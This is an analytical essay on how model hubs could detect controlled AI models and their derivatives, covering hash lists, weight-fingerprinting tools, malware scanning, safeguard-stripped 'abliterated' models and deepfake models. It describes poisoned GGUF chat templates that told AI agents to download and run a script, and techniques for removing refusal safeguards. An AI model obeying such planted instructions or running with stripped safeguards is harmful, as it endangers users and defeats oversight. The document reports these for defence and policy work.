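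The comparison with model screening is weakest on what a match means. PhotoDNA tests whether two files show nearly the same picture. Steinebach found that it sometimes matches separate photographs from one series, such as shots of the same giraffes with their heads in different positions. A reviewer can see that mistake immediately. Two fine-tunes of the same open model also resemble each other, but a reviewer who opened the files would see only billions of numbers. The reviewer would need further measurements, or training records from the person who made the model, to decide whether one descends from the other.

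Even a correct match is less informative for a model than for a picture. A cropped copy of an abuse image is still an abuse image. But if someone removed half the layers of Heron, the fictional controlled model, and retrained the rest to sort customer emails, the result might have lost every ability that made the government want to control it. A ban on all derivatives would still cover the email sorter, while weight matching would miss a distilled model that had kept some of those abilities.

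File size matters less than one might expect, because a hub receives far fewer models than a social network receives pictures and can therefore use a slower test. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wanted a system that could analyse an image in under two milliseconds, whereas modelDNA takes two minutes per model, 60,000 times as long. Its fingerprint is also about 10,000 times larger than PhotoDNA's 144 bytes.

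The reference copies are dangerous in both cases, for different reasons. The IWF has to keep its collection of abuse images secure, and even the hashes are sensitive. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye recovered rough faces and body shapes from them. A model fingerprint reveals much less because it is far too small to rebuild the model from.

The original weights are a bigger worry. If researchers invented a better fingerprint, somebody would have to run it on the original weights of every listed model, and a reviewer might need those weights to settle a disputed match. An authority that kept copies of all the closed models it controlled would be a very attractive target for thieves. It would be safer to leave each model with its developer and request new fingerprints when necessary, but the authority would then have to trust the developer's fingerprints or send an inspector to watch the developer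 compute them.

### Lists that grow beyond their first purpose

Matching software works the same way whatever is on the list. Steinebach warns that anyone running a system built to find abuse images could repurpose it by swapping the list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that governments that required phones to scan messages before encrypting them could later extend the scanning to political dissent or use it to identify whistleblowers.

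The database of terrorist material that technology companies share has already widened in this way, though for more benign reasons. It is run through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). At first it covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which left out material from attackers who belonged to no group. GIFCT (2021) published a collection of papers on widening it. One proposed a way to classify "post-organizational" extremism, and another suggested placing material on a continuum of extremism. By 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT (2026).

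Anyone can check whether a group is on the United Nations list, but reasonable people may disagree about how extreme a piece of writing is. This makes a lone attacker's manifesto harder to classify, though GIFCT's wish to include one is understandable. A hash also contains no information about context. A journalist may post the same clip as a recruiter, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes*, which describes a separate list, acknowledges that context often determines whether terrorist content breaks a platform's rules or the law.

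GIFCT replies that terrorists change how they use the internet, so a list that never changed would become less useful. Its staff, arguing for a broader database, also said that technical solutions should be based on rights. GIFCT has since reviewed its criteria for adding material. It also asked a research consortium on terrorism for recommendations on transparency and accuracy, and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry them out during 2025. It added two elected members to its board that year.

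I expect these changes to help, but they only affect procedure. Independent checks on a random sample of the 2.4 million entries would be better evidence that the list contains what it should.

YouTube has also expanded the system around Content ID. In August 2026 it renamed its Copyright menu "Claims" and began showing complaints about AI-generated likenesses there beside copyright matches, according to Rijo (2026) in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. Many people will welcome the change, which YouTube made openly, but it also shows how readily a platform can add a new kind of complaint once it has a process for handling the old kind.

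A government could guard against this more easily with models than with abuse images, because it can publish the names of the models it controls and the legal basis for each, while nobody can publish a catalogue of abuse images. Apple's planned list would have contained only hashes supplied by more than one child safety organisation, and iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review for its new CSAM detection feature* describes Apple's offer to let auditors verify this. Countries that shared a model list could likewise require two governments to approve each entry.

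Each entry would need that scrutiny because it could affect many models. When the IWF adds a picture to its list, platforms block copies of that picture. If a government added Qwen to a list that covered derivatives, hubs would have to flag copies of Qwen and everything other people had built on it.

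## How can a hub tell that an uploaded model descends from a listed one?

A hub can compare samples or summaries of two models' weights to recognise most derivatives that inherit weights from a listed model. In small tests, current tools find nearly all fine-tunes and quantised copies, and usually recognise merges and models with parts removed. Adapter files need separate treatment, and distilled models usually go undetected. A match alone doesn't show which model came first.

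### Exact hashes

Hugging Face already has an exact hash for the weight files it stores. Its storage system for large files, Git LFS, replaces each one in the model's repository with a small pointer file that contains the large file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code. SHA-Index, a community registry of model files, collects these hashes from the pointers without downloading any weights.

Exact hashing is a good first check because many people who re-upload a banned file won't bother to change it. Checking an upload against a list of hashes takes a fraction of a second, and accidental matches are so unlikely that a hub can ignore them.

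Matching file hashes fails as soon as anything in the file changes, even if the model does not. Developers often publish weights in the safetensors format, and people who run models at home often convert them to GGUF, which gives the file a new hash. Splitting the same weights across four files instead of two also produces new hashes. A hub could avoid the splitting problem by hashing each block of numbers separately, but rounding the numbers would still change every hash.

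SHA-Index also uses hashes to trace a file's origin, treating the repository with the earliest timestamp as the source. This is reasonable when developers publish their own models on Hugging Face. After a leak, it could misidentify the source, because the earliest repository may belong to the leaker, as it did with Miqu.

### Comparing the weights themselves

A hub can compare the uploaded model's weights with the listed model's, position by position, and measure how closely they match. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only a little. If two models are instead trained from different random starting weights, their final weights have almost nothing in common at each position, even if their designs are identical.

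The usual measure is cosine similarity. The software multiplies each number in one model by the number in the same position in the other, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of the two sets. The answer is 1 if the sets are identical apart from scale, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a heavily quantised copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape.

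This comparison works only if corresponding weights are in the same positions in both models. Their positions can change even when nobody is trying to hide a model's origin. The standard program for converting Llama-type models to GGUF, for example, reorders some rows of the weights, so modelDNA has to restore the original order before comparing the models.

The general problem is that a model can store different numbers and still behave identically. One example is attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter for the current one. Each layer has a query matrix and a key matrix (grids of numbers), which it uses to turn words into queries and keys. It then multiplies queries by keys to score each pair of words. Those scores depend on the two matrices only through their product, the query matrix times the transpose of the key matrix (the key matrix with its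 rows and columns swapped). Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12.

Suppose a query matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and a key matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying both on the right by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates each row by a quarter turn.

| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, −1), (1, 0) |
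| Key matrix | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (0, −2), (1, −1) |
| Query matrix × transposed key matrix | (2, 3), (0, 1) | (2, 3), (0, 1) |

Each entry in the product comes from one row of the query matrix and one row of the key matrix. The top right entry, for example, is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 before the rotation and 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 after it. The product stays the same for any rotation R, because QR(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ and a rotation times its transpose is the identity matrix, which leaves QKᵀ.

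But multiplying the matching entries of the two query matrices and adding the results gives 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The cosine similarity is therefore zero, as if the models were unrelated, even though every attention score is the same. A better fingerprint has to measure something that stays fixed, such as the product of the query and key matrices.

### AWM

Most current models also rotate queries and keys to keep track of word order, so only some rotations leave the scores unchanged. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out which changes to the attention weights leave a model's behavior unchanged, then designed a comparison that ignores them.

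AWM begins with the embedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the model's vocabulary and a column for each internal feature. Two models may store their features in different orders, so AWM compares every column in one model with every column in the other and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two vocabularies can differ, since about 100 shared tokens are enough.

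Next, AWM uses that pairing to line up the query and key matrices in each layer and compares them using centred kernel alignment. This measures how far rows that resemble each other in one model's matrix also resemble each other in the other's. A rotation doesn't affect the result because it turns all the rows together, leaving their resemblance to each other unchanged. AWM averages the results over all layers to give a similarity score, which Zeng and colleagues report on a scale up to 100.

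They tested AWM on 150 pairs of models: 60 in which one model descended from the other and 90 unrelated. The 60 derivatives included ten of each of these types:

- fine-tunes on example answers
- models with long further training on new text or code
- models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers
- language models extended to handle images, video or sound
- pruned models, which have had layers or other parts removed
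- "upcycled" models, which someone has expanded by turning parts of the network into several specialised copies

AWM perfectly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones. The chatbot Vicuna-7B scored 99.95 against its parent, Llama 2, while no unrelated pair scored above 1.5. On the same unrelated pairs, REEF, which compares the models' internal activity instead of their weights, gave average scores of 42 and 47 for the two model sizes tested, and some pairs scored over 95.

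The derivatives' scores varied widely despite the perfect result. Zeng and colleagues mostly report how many standard deviations each derivative lies from the unrelated pairs, but these figures can be converted back to the original scale. On that scale, Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, scores about 38. A pruned one-billion-weight model descended from the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 scores only about 4. That is still above every unrelated pair, but a hub that had set its threshold at 5 to be safe would have missed it.

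### GhostSpec

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a tool that multiplies the query and key matrices in each layer, and separately multiplies the layer's other two attention matrices, value and output. GhostSpec summarises each product by its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. For the small product in the example, with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1), the singular values are about 3.70 and 0.54. Reordering the product's rows or columns doesn't change these values, so GhostSpec doesn't need AWM's column matching.

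GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values in each layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and measures how far apart the two models' values are. If one model has more layers, GhostSpec searches for the best way to line up the two sets of layers, with a penalty for each layer it skips. A simpler version compares only how the average singular value rises and falls from layer to layer.

On 55 pairs, most of them built around Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the detailed version had an F1 score of 0.987 and the simpler one 0.973. F1 combines precision with the share of related pairs that a tool finds, and 1 is perfect. These scores correspond to about one and two mistakes, respectively. But Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to maximize F1 on these same pairs. A hub would have to set its threshold before seeing the uploads, so it should expect to do somewhat worse.

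GhostSpec also examined the Pangu dispute and found a similarity of 0.93 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It describes this as a potential connection that needs more evidence. I think that caution is right, because the same comparisons gave 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which different companies developed. If those two are unrelated, 0.93 is weaker evidence of descent than it seems.

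### Cisco's kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit combines several weaker measurements. It starts with the models' configuration files, which describe their size and design, and settles some cases without opening the weights. This is quick, but a hub enforcing a ban should probably check the weights in every case, because separate developers can train models to the same specification.

If the configuration is ambiguous, the kit takes five measurements from the weights. Two are of the embeddings, and cover how the tokens' rows are arranged relative to one another and how large they are. The third is of the normalisation layers, small sets of numbers that fine-tuning barely changes. The fourth compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, and the fifth directly compares a sample of the weights. The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1 and counts 0.70 or more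 as a match. If it can't take one of the measurements, perhaps because the models have different numbers of layers, it relies on the others.

Cisco leaves vocabulary out of the score. StableLM and Pythia, for example, split text into tokens the same way, so counting vocabulary would make them look related even though neither descends from the other.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and reported four errors. These involved models drastically shrunk through distillation or given a completely new vocabulary. By that description, the kit missed four derivatives, so it found 51 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the unrelated ones. The models in the kit's database range from 135 million weights to over 70 billion.

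All three tests are small, and each team ran its own, so the results provide little evidence of how often a hub with millions of models would make a false match. The tests also rely heavily on models that are older and smaller than those a government is likely to control. Given the weaknesses that Mai and colleagues describe, a hub would probably miss more models when someone tries to hide their origin.

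### How each kind of derivative fares

Fine-tunes are the only kind of derivative in this table for which all three teams published test results.

| Derivative | AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Model Provenance Kit (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Found all | High scores | Found all |
| Merge of several models | No results | High scores | No separate results |
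| Quantised copy | No results | No results | Found all |
| Adapter file on its own | Lacks the matrices AWM needs | Lacks the matrices GhostSpec needs | Tested only after merging into a base model |
| Distilled model | No results | No results | Missed some drastically shrunken ones |

Fine-tuned models are easy to trace to their parents because fine-tuning changes so little. Models altered more drastically are harder to trace, and different tools fail on different alterations. modelDNA found no match between SOLAR-10.7B and its parent because SOLAR's developers had expanded the parent from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA doesn't line up models of different depths. GhostSpec does, and it gave another expanded model, with 11 billion weights, a score of 0.976 against Mistral-7B. A hub would therefore catch more derivatives by running two tools that work differently.

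**Merges.** Merging is mostly simple arithmetic on weights, so a screener can sometimes work out which models were combined and in what proportions. Suppose a user merges two fine-tunes of Heron, the fictional controlled model, in a 60/40 ratio. Each weight in the merged model is then 0.6 times the corresponding weight in the first fine-tune plus 0.4 times the corresponding weight in the second. The same holds for the weights that modelDNA samples, so it can search for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model's fingerprint.

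Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, whose author had published its merge proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%. They recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% without any weights beyond the fingerprints. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous. Two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added a lot of noise, so the evidence for a merge fell below the tool's threshold.

People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, so a merge of Heron fine-tunes would look about as much like Heron as an ordinary fine-tune does. A hub could flag it without knowing which fine-tunes were merged or in what proportions. Those details matter when the list names a particular fine-tune, as a list of abuse generators would. modelDNA can work out proportions only for the candidate parents it is given, and a missing parent distorts the result. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one model's true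 parent out of the candidates, the tool attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent.

**Quantised copies.** Quantising a model rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, often 16. The rounding errors are small and go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of numbers. Reading the file can be harder than comparing the weights. modelDNA can unpack GGUF files but not GPTQ, another common format. It gave no verdict on the packed weights of a GPTQ copy, but still ranked the true parent first using the parts it could read.

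At 16 levels or fewer, modelDNA also can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a light fine-tune. This wouldn't matter if the law covered both, but a hub would need a finer test if the law covered plain copies but not fine-tunes.

Adding an unknown adapter to Heron and fingerprinting the result wouldn't show which base the adapter was made for, because the result would resemble Heron whatever the adapter was.

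The simplest source is the adapter's configuration file, which names the base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes checking this name against the intended base. One adapter's page on Hugging Face presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. The check helps catch honest mistakes like this one, but anyone can edit the name.

*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) shows how to identify the base model from an adapter's weights alone. An adapter stores each change to the base as two thin matrices. Many different pairs have the same product, so the method compares products, as GhostSpec does with attention. Adapters trained on the same base for the same task tend to change it in similar directions, while the directions are nearly unrelated for adapters of different bases. A hub could therefore train some reference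 adapters on each candidate base and see which group a new adapter most resembles.

This method reliably picked the right base among seven versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. But the hub would need to know roughly what the adapter was for, and Kawamoto and colleagues didn't test language models. They also showed that a known adapter remains detectable after someone adds it to adapters from other bases. It is harder to distinguish from an adapter that someone else trained on the same base for the same task.

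How much a missed adapter matters depends on what is on the list. An adapter for Heron is of little use without Heron, and a hub that missed one would not have distributed the controlled weights. With an abuse generator, the adapter itself may be the listed file, so the hub should compare the upload directly with the listed adapters.

**Distilled models.** Distillation is the hardest case because the new model (the student) inherits no weights from the model it learns from. The student might start from random weights and end up with weights unlike any other model's. Perhaps more often, it starts as another developer's open model. If a company fine-tuned Qwen on a million of Heron's answers, a weight fingerprint would correctly trace the result to Qwen but show no link to Heron.

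Some distilled students do inherit weights that a hub could find, because their developers build them from a few of the teacher's own layers before training them on its outputs. For students that inherit no weights, a better weight fingerprint won't help, and a hub would need other evidence, such as the developer's training records or tests of the model's outputs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found output tests workable given an earlier version of the student and a list of possible teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for image models that uses the student's weights and access to the teacher.

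### Which model came first

Similarity is the same in both directions, so a score of 0.99 between quiet-river-v2 and Heron doesn't show which model came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Upload dates help a little, but they only prove that a file existed by then. The developer of a closed model may have finished it long before anyone uploaded a copy.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models descends from the other. The parent is like a town with two roads leaving in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other, each leading to a fine-tune. From the end of one road, the parent and the other fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction, because the way to both leads back towards the town.

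The "directions" here are the differences between one model's weights and another's. If the two fine-tunes moved equally far in completely unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between the differences would be 0 measured from the parent and about 0.71 measured from either fine-tune. The language models that Li and colleagues tested came fairly close to this, averaging 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. Their rule is therefore to measure from both models and call the one with the lower figure the parent.

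In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions using one extra model. Averaging over all the available extra models raised accuracy to 99.4%. The method also worked when the child was quantised or two fine-tunes were merged. It is less reliable when the child has changed much less than the extra model has, or when both have changed in similar ways. The test judged accuracy against what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, and a few of those declarations could be wrong.

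More often, a hub would need to tell a model's descendants from its siblings, which are separate fine-tunes of the same base model. Suppose Heron and another company's model were both fine-tuned from an open model called Osprey. In principle, the same geometry can distinguish the other company's model from Heron's descendants. Measured from Osprey, a descendant of Heron lies partly in Heron's direction, while a separate fine-tune lies in a different direction.

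Telling a listed model's descendants from its siblings is harder in practice than finding their common parent. Li and colleagues used one extra model to distinguish parent–child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%. A hub might do better if it already knew that Osprey was the common parent, so the list should include Osprey's fingerprint for comparison, without making Osprey a controlled model.

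Companies often release a series of models in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a developer and similar methods but have different weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined over 110 pairs of models and found that AWM scores pairs from the same series as low as unrelated models. They treat this as a weakness and propose a measure that recognises a series by how the overall size of the weights varies through the layers.

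For screening, AWM's low score seems more useful. A law restricting the 7B model and its derivatives would not cover a 3B model the company had trained separately, so a tool that grouped the two would produce false matches. A government that wanted to restrict the whole series could list each size.

### Checking one upload against many listed models

A compact fingerprint makes it practical to check an upload against a long list of models, because the hub has to read the upload only once. modelDNA samples models of the same shape at the same positions, so it can compare their fingerprints without rereading either file.

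Bin Adil and Aamir's merge calculations use about 500,000 sampled numbers per model. At that size, comparing an upload with 1,000 listed models would take about 500 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in around a second. The 1,000 fingerprints would occupy about 1.5 gigabytes. Reading the upload would take two minutes, far longer than comparing it with the whole list.

GhostSpec also suits this arrangement. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and matrices 4,096 numbers wide, so two sets of singular values per layer come to at most about 260,000 numbers, or one megabyte. Cisco's kit similarly saves its measurements, and its scan mode compares one model with the whole database.

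AWM is a poor first check because it works on the matrices of both models. Each comparison takes up to 30 seconds on a graphics card, so 1,000 comparisons could take more than eight hours. The hub would also need part of the controlled model's weights, which is a security problem. AWM makes more sense as a second check, after a compact fingerprint has narrowed the list to one or two candidates. If the listed model is closed, its developer could run AWM on its own machines, and the hub would only have to send the suspicious upload.

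## What do model hubs already scan for and remove?

Hugging Face checks uploads with several malware scanners, but it mostly warns users about suspicious files and still lets them download them. It also prohibits models made for cyberattacks or sexual deepfakes, but it enforces those rules unevenly, sometimes only after a journalist has sent it a list of links. A government that wanted hubs to look for controlled models could reuse much of the scanning system, but it would need the hubs to block files as well as label them.

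### Malicious code

Some model files can carry malware because their formats store more than numbers. The best-known example is pickle, a format for saving Python objects that includes instructions for rebuilding them. A program that loads the file follows those instructions, and an attacker can add others, such as a command to send the user's passwords to a server. The newer safetensors format holds only weights, and loading a file in that format cannot run code.

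According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs files through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, whenever someone adds or changes them. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, provides the scanning and has added checks for dangerous pickle files. Hugging Face also uses PickleScan, and the security companies JFrog and Protect AI scan models too. When a user opens a file's page, the hub looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's malware database (VirusTotal, 2025). Hugging Face therefore already checks files against an outside list, but this check finds only exact copies of listed files.

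Hugging Face shows a badge beside each scanned file and a warning if any file in the repository looks unsafe. It advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again. In 2024 JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* pointed out that people could download files marked "unsafe", and Hugging Face's documentation still describes only warnings.

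Blocking every flagged file would stop a lot of ordinary work. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models as of April 2025, but probably few of those models were attacks. An earlier study that looked for deliberately malicious models found 91 among more than 705,000. Hugging Face acknowledges on its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

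The scanners also miss real attacks. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested 145,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle with ModelShield, a tool they built that runs each model in isolation and monitors what it tries to do to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan caught only 56% of the 41, while the best of the other scanners caught 93%. One model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine stayed up undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times. The true detection rates may be lower, because the 41 include only attacks that ModelShield detected.

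ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, checking 4,000 new models a day would take about 14 machine-hours, or somewhat more if a few large models took much longer. That is a small amount of computing for a company of Hugging Face's size.

Scanners also miss some files because of their size or format. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that the hub's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, although its documentation had earlier stated that every file would be scanned. Even the 4.4-gigabyte quantised copy of Mistral-7B would be too large. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that none of the hub's scanners could read Skops, a format that Hugging Face promotes as secure. Protect AI's scanner shows "No issue" for formats it cannot read, which a user could easily take to mean that the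 file is safe.

A fingerprint scanner would need a clearer label for files it could not read. For example, modelDNA cannot unpack GPTQ files. If a hub using it reported "no match" for a GPTQ copy of a controlled model, the uploader would have official-looking evidence that the file was fine.

Some attackers deliver malware through accompanying scripts rather than the model weights. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware (The Hacker News, 2026). The repository recorded 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026).

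### A scan of every public repository

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because one person can download a model several times and many who downloaded these may never have triggered the malware.

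All five models were GGUF files, and Düzgün looked for malicious material in two parts of them. One is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads and can add instructions the user never sees. The other is the space after the last weights, which the software running the model ignores. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

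An account called Mir2k used both parts. It uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a Windows trojan at the end of each file and a harmless template. On 26 November it changed the templates so that the models would start every answer with a command. Pasting that command into Windows' PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and run it. The other account, timdedid, wrote templates that told AI agents to download and run a script whenever a user's message contained "What is".

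The reassuringly small count of five in 3.27 million covers only these kinds of attack. Ali and Case found eight times as many malicious models in a far smaller sample because they looked for other kinds of malicious behaviour.

Mir2k's delay also matters for model screening. Someone could upload a harmless model, wait for the hub to approve it, and then replace the weights with a controlled model's. To catch this, a hub would have to take a new fingerprint whenever the weights changed, as Hugging Face already reruns its virus scan.

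Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within about two days of the scan. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had been downloaded 2,807 times by then. But on 29 November Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama, another platform for sharing models, with 173 downloads. Ollama publishes each file's SHA-256 hash, so Cornelißen could identify the copy without downloading it, by matching its hash to one in Düzgün's report. Ollama could have made the same comparison just as easily.

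### How much data a full scan has to read

The hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal. Downloading them all over one 10-gigabit-per-second line at full speed would take about 24 days.

Düzgün's checks needed much less data than that. The chat template is near the start of a GGUF file, in a header that also gives the position of the last weights. A scanner can compare that position with the file's size to detect any extra data at the end, and then fetch only those bytes. An earlier project listed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, scanned GGUF templates by requesting only each file's header.

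Fingerprinting requires reading more data than the header, but only a small part of each file. The table compares how long the data takes to transfer over the same line. The last two rows assume one model per repository, with either 10 megabytes for its header or the 100 to 300 megabytes that modelDNA reads from a seven-billion-weight model.

| What the scanner reads | Total data | Time on a 10-gigabit line |
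|---|---|---|
| Every file in full | 2.56 petabytes | 24 days |
| A modelDNA sample | 23 to 68 terabytes | 5 to 15 hours |
| The header only | 2.3 terabytes | 30 minutes |

Many repositories contain several quantised versions of a model, so the two shorter times could increase severalfold in practice. But Hugging Face could split the work across many machines close to its storage. Either way, moving the data would not be a serious obstacle to screening.

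### Models without safeguards

Hubs can ban malware without much argument because almost nobody wants it. Hugging Face's content policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but that rule is much harder to apply. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. These tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

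In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, that an uploader called Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Audnai's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users have to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account, dealignai, described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware, and that model also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others. Judging models by their labels would explain why Audnai's second model stayed up, but not why dealignai's did.

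Critics want the hub to do more. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, complained that anyone can now get nearly the best AI capabilities without guardrails. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thought that offering ready-made models to everyone was a different matter. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. CrowdStrike sells security software and Anthropic sells competing models, so both have a commercial interest in the issue, but other researchers can repeat Anthropic's tests.

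Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool called Heretic for removing safeguards, defends hosting these models. Weidmann argues that removing safeguards makes a model answer questions but does not mean anyone will use it for harm. A company testing its own defences, for example, might need a model that will write an attack. Arditi told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn".

Woodward is probably right that ready-made models help people who would not otherwise bother. Removing those models would do less to stop a capable attacker, who could download the original GLM-5.3 and run Heretic on it.

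A fingerprint could help the hub find unlabelled GLM-5.3 derivatives, but most of those would be lawful. The hub could then send each one a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Audnai claims that the abliterated GLM-5.3 still on the hub refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Such a test would work for a ban on models without safeguards, but Hugging Face's rule concerns what a model was designed to do, so a person would still have to read the description and judge.

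### Models made for sexual deepfakes

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) has the best count of deepfake models: almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, many of them adapters. The variants were mostly on Civitai and had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% targeted women.

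For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models and relied instead on names, descriptions and tags, especially Civitai's "Celebrity" tag. The 35,000 models therefore include some that are not sexual, though many carried tags or descriptions suggesting sexual use, which the platforms' rules prohibited. The count also leaves out models that people share privately. Civitai could have found most of these models without a sophisticated detector, because their uploaders had tagged them.

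In July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics investigated Hugging Face's "Spaces", demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser. Hugging Face had about 1.5 million of them that month. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) studied the most widely used Spaces and some that the investigators created themselves. It found that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. These figures probably do not represent how people use Hugging Face as a whole.

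The investigators also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces for safeguards. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the images they produced, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures, according to a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Moon (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* that, in a smaller test, seven of nine leading image-editing Spaces complied with a request to undress a woman.

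Weight matching would do little about those Spaces, because an ordinary image-editing model can undress someone in a photo without any special training. Checking prompts and outputs would help more. Hugging Face could require that of Spaces because they run on its platform, but it cannot check what people do with a model after they download it.

### Re-uploads after a ban

Removing models from one platform can lead users to re-upload them to another. 404 Media found in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face. Some users had shared a program on Hugging Face for copying Civitai models there in batches. A study that 404 Media had covered found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. If all the re-uploads came from that group, about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face. The re-uploads show that people move models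 after bans, but not how many users followed the models or how many models went elsewhere.

Batch copying probably left most of the files unchanged, so exact hashes would have matched them. Civitai could have hashed each file before deleting it and sent the list to Hugging Face. The copy that Cornelißen found on Ollama would have been even easier to detect, since the hash was already public.

Hugging Face was slow to act even when outsiders found models for making deepfake pornography on its site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some of the models journalists had sent it links to, but left others up and did not ban the prolific uploaders. Hugging Face executives had written earlier that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole", which is partly true, but only the company can close accounts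 on its site.

Better screening on the large hubs may also push people to places where nobody screens. Mai and colleagues note that useful signals, such as download counts and declared base models, disappear when people share models through file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels.

### Technical problems and company choices

Some of the remaining problems need research. Existing scanners cannot read every format, and attackers can hide code from them. Deepfake adapters are a harder problem when their names reveal nothing about their content. If a woman suspects that a model on a hub was trained on her photographs, the obvious test is to generate images and compare them with her face, but this could create new intimate images of her. Mai and colleagues suggest that a platform might one day compare a photograph directly with an adapter's weights, but nobody has built a reliable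 tool for that.

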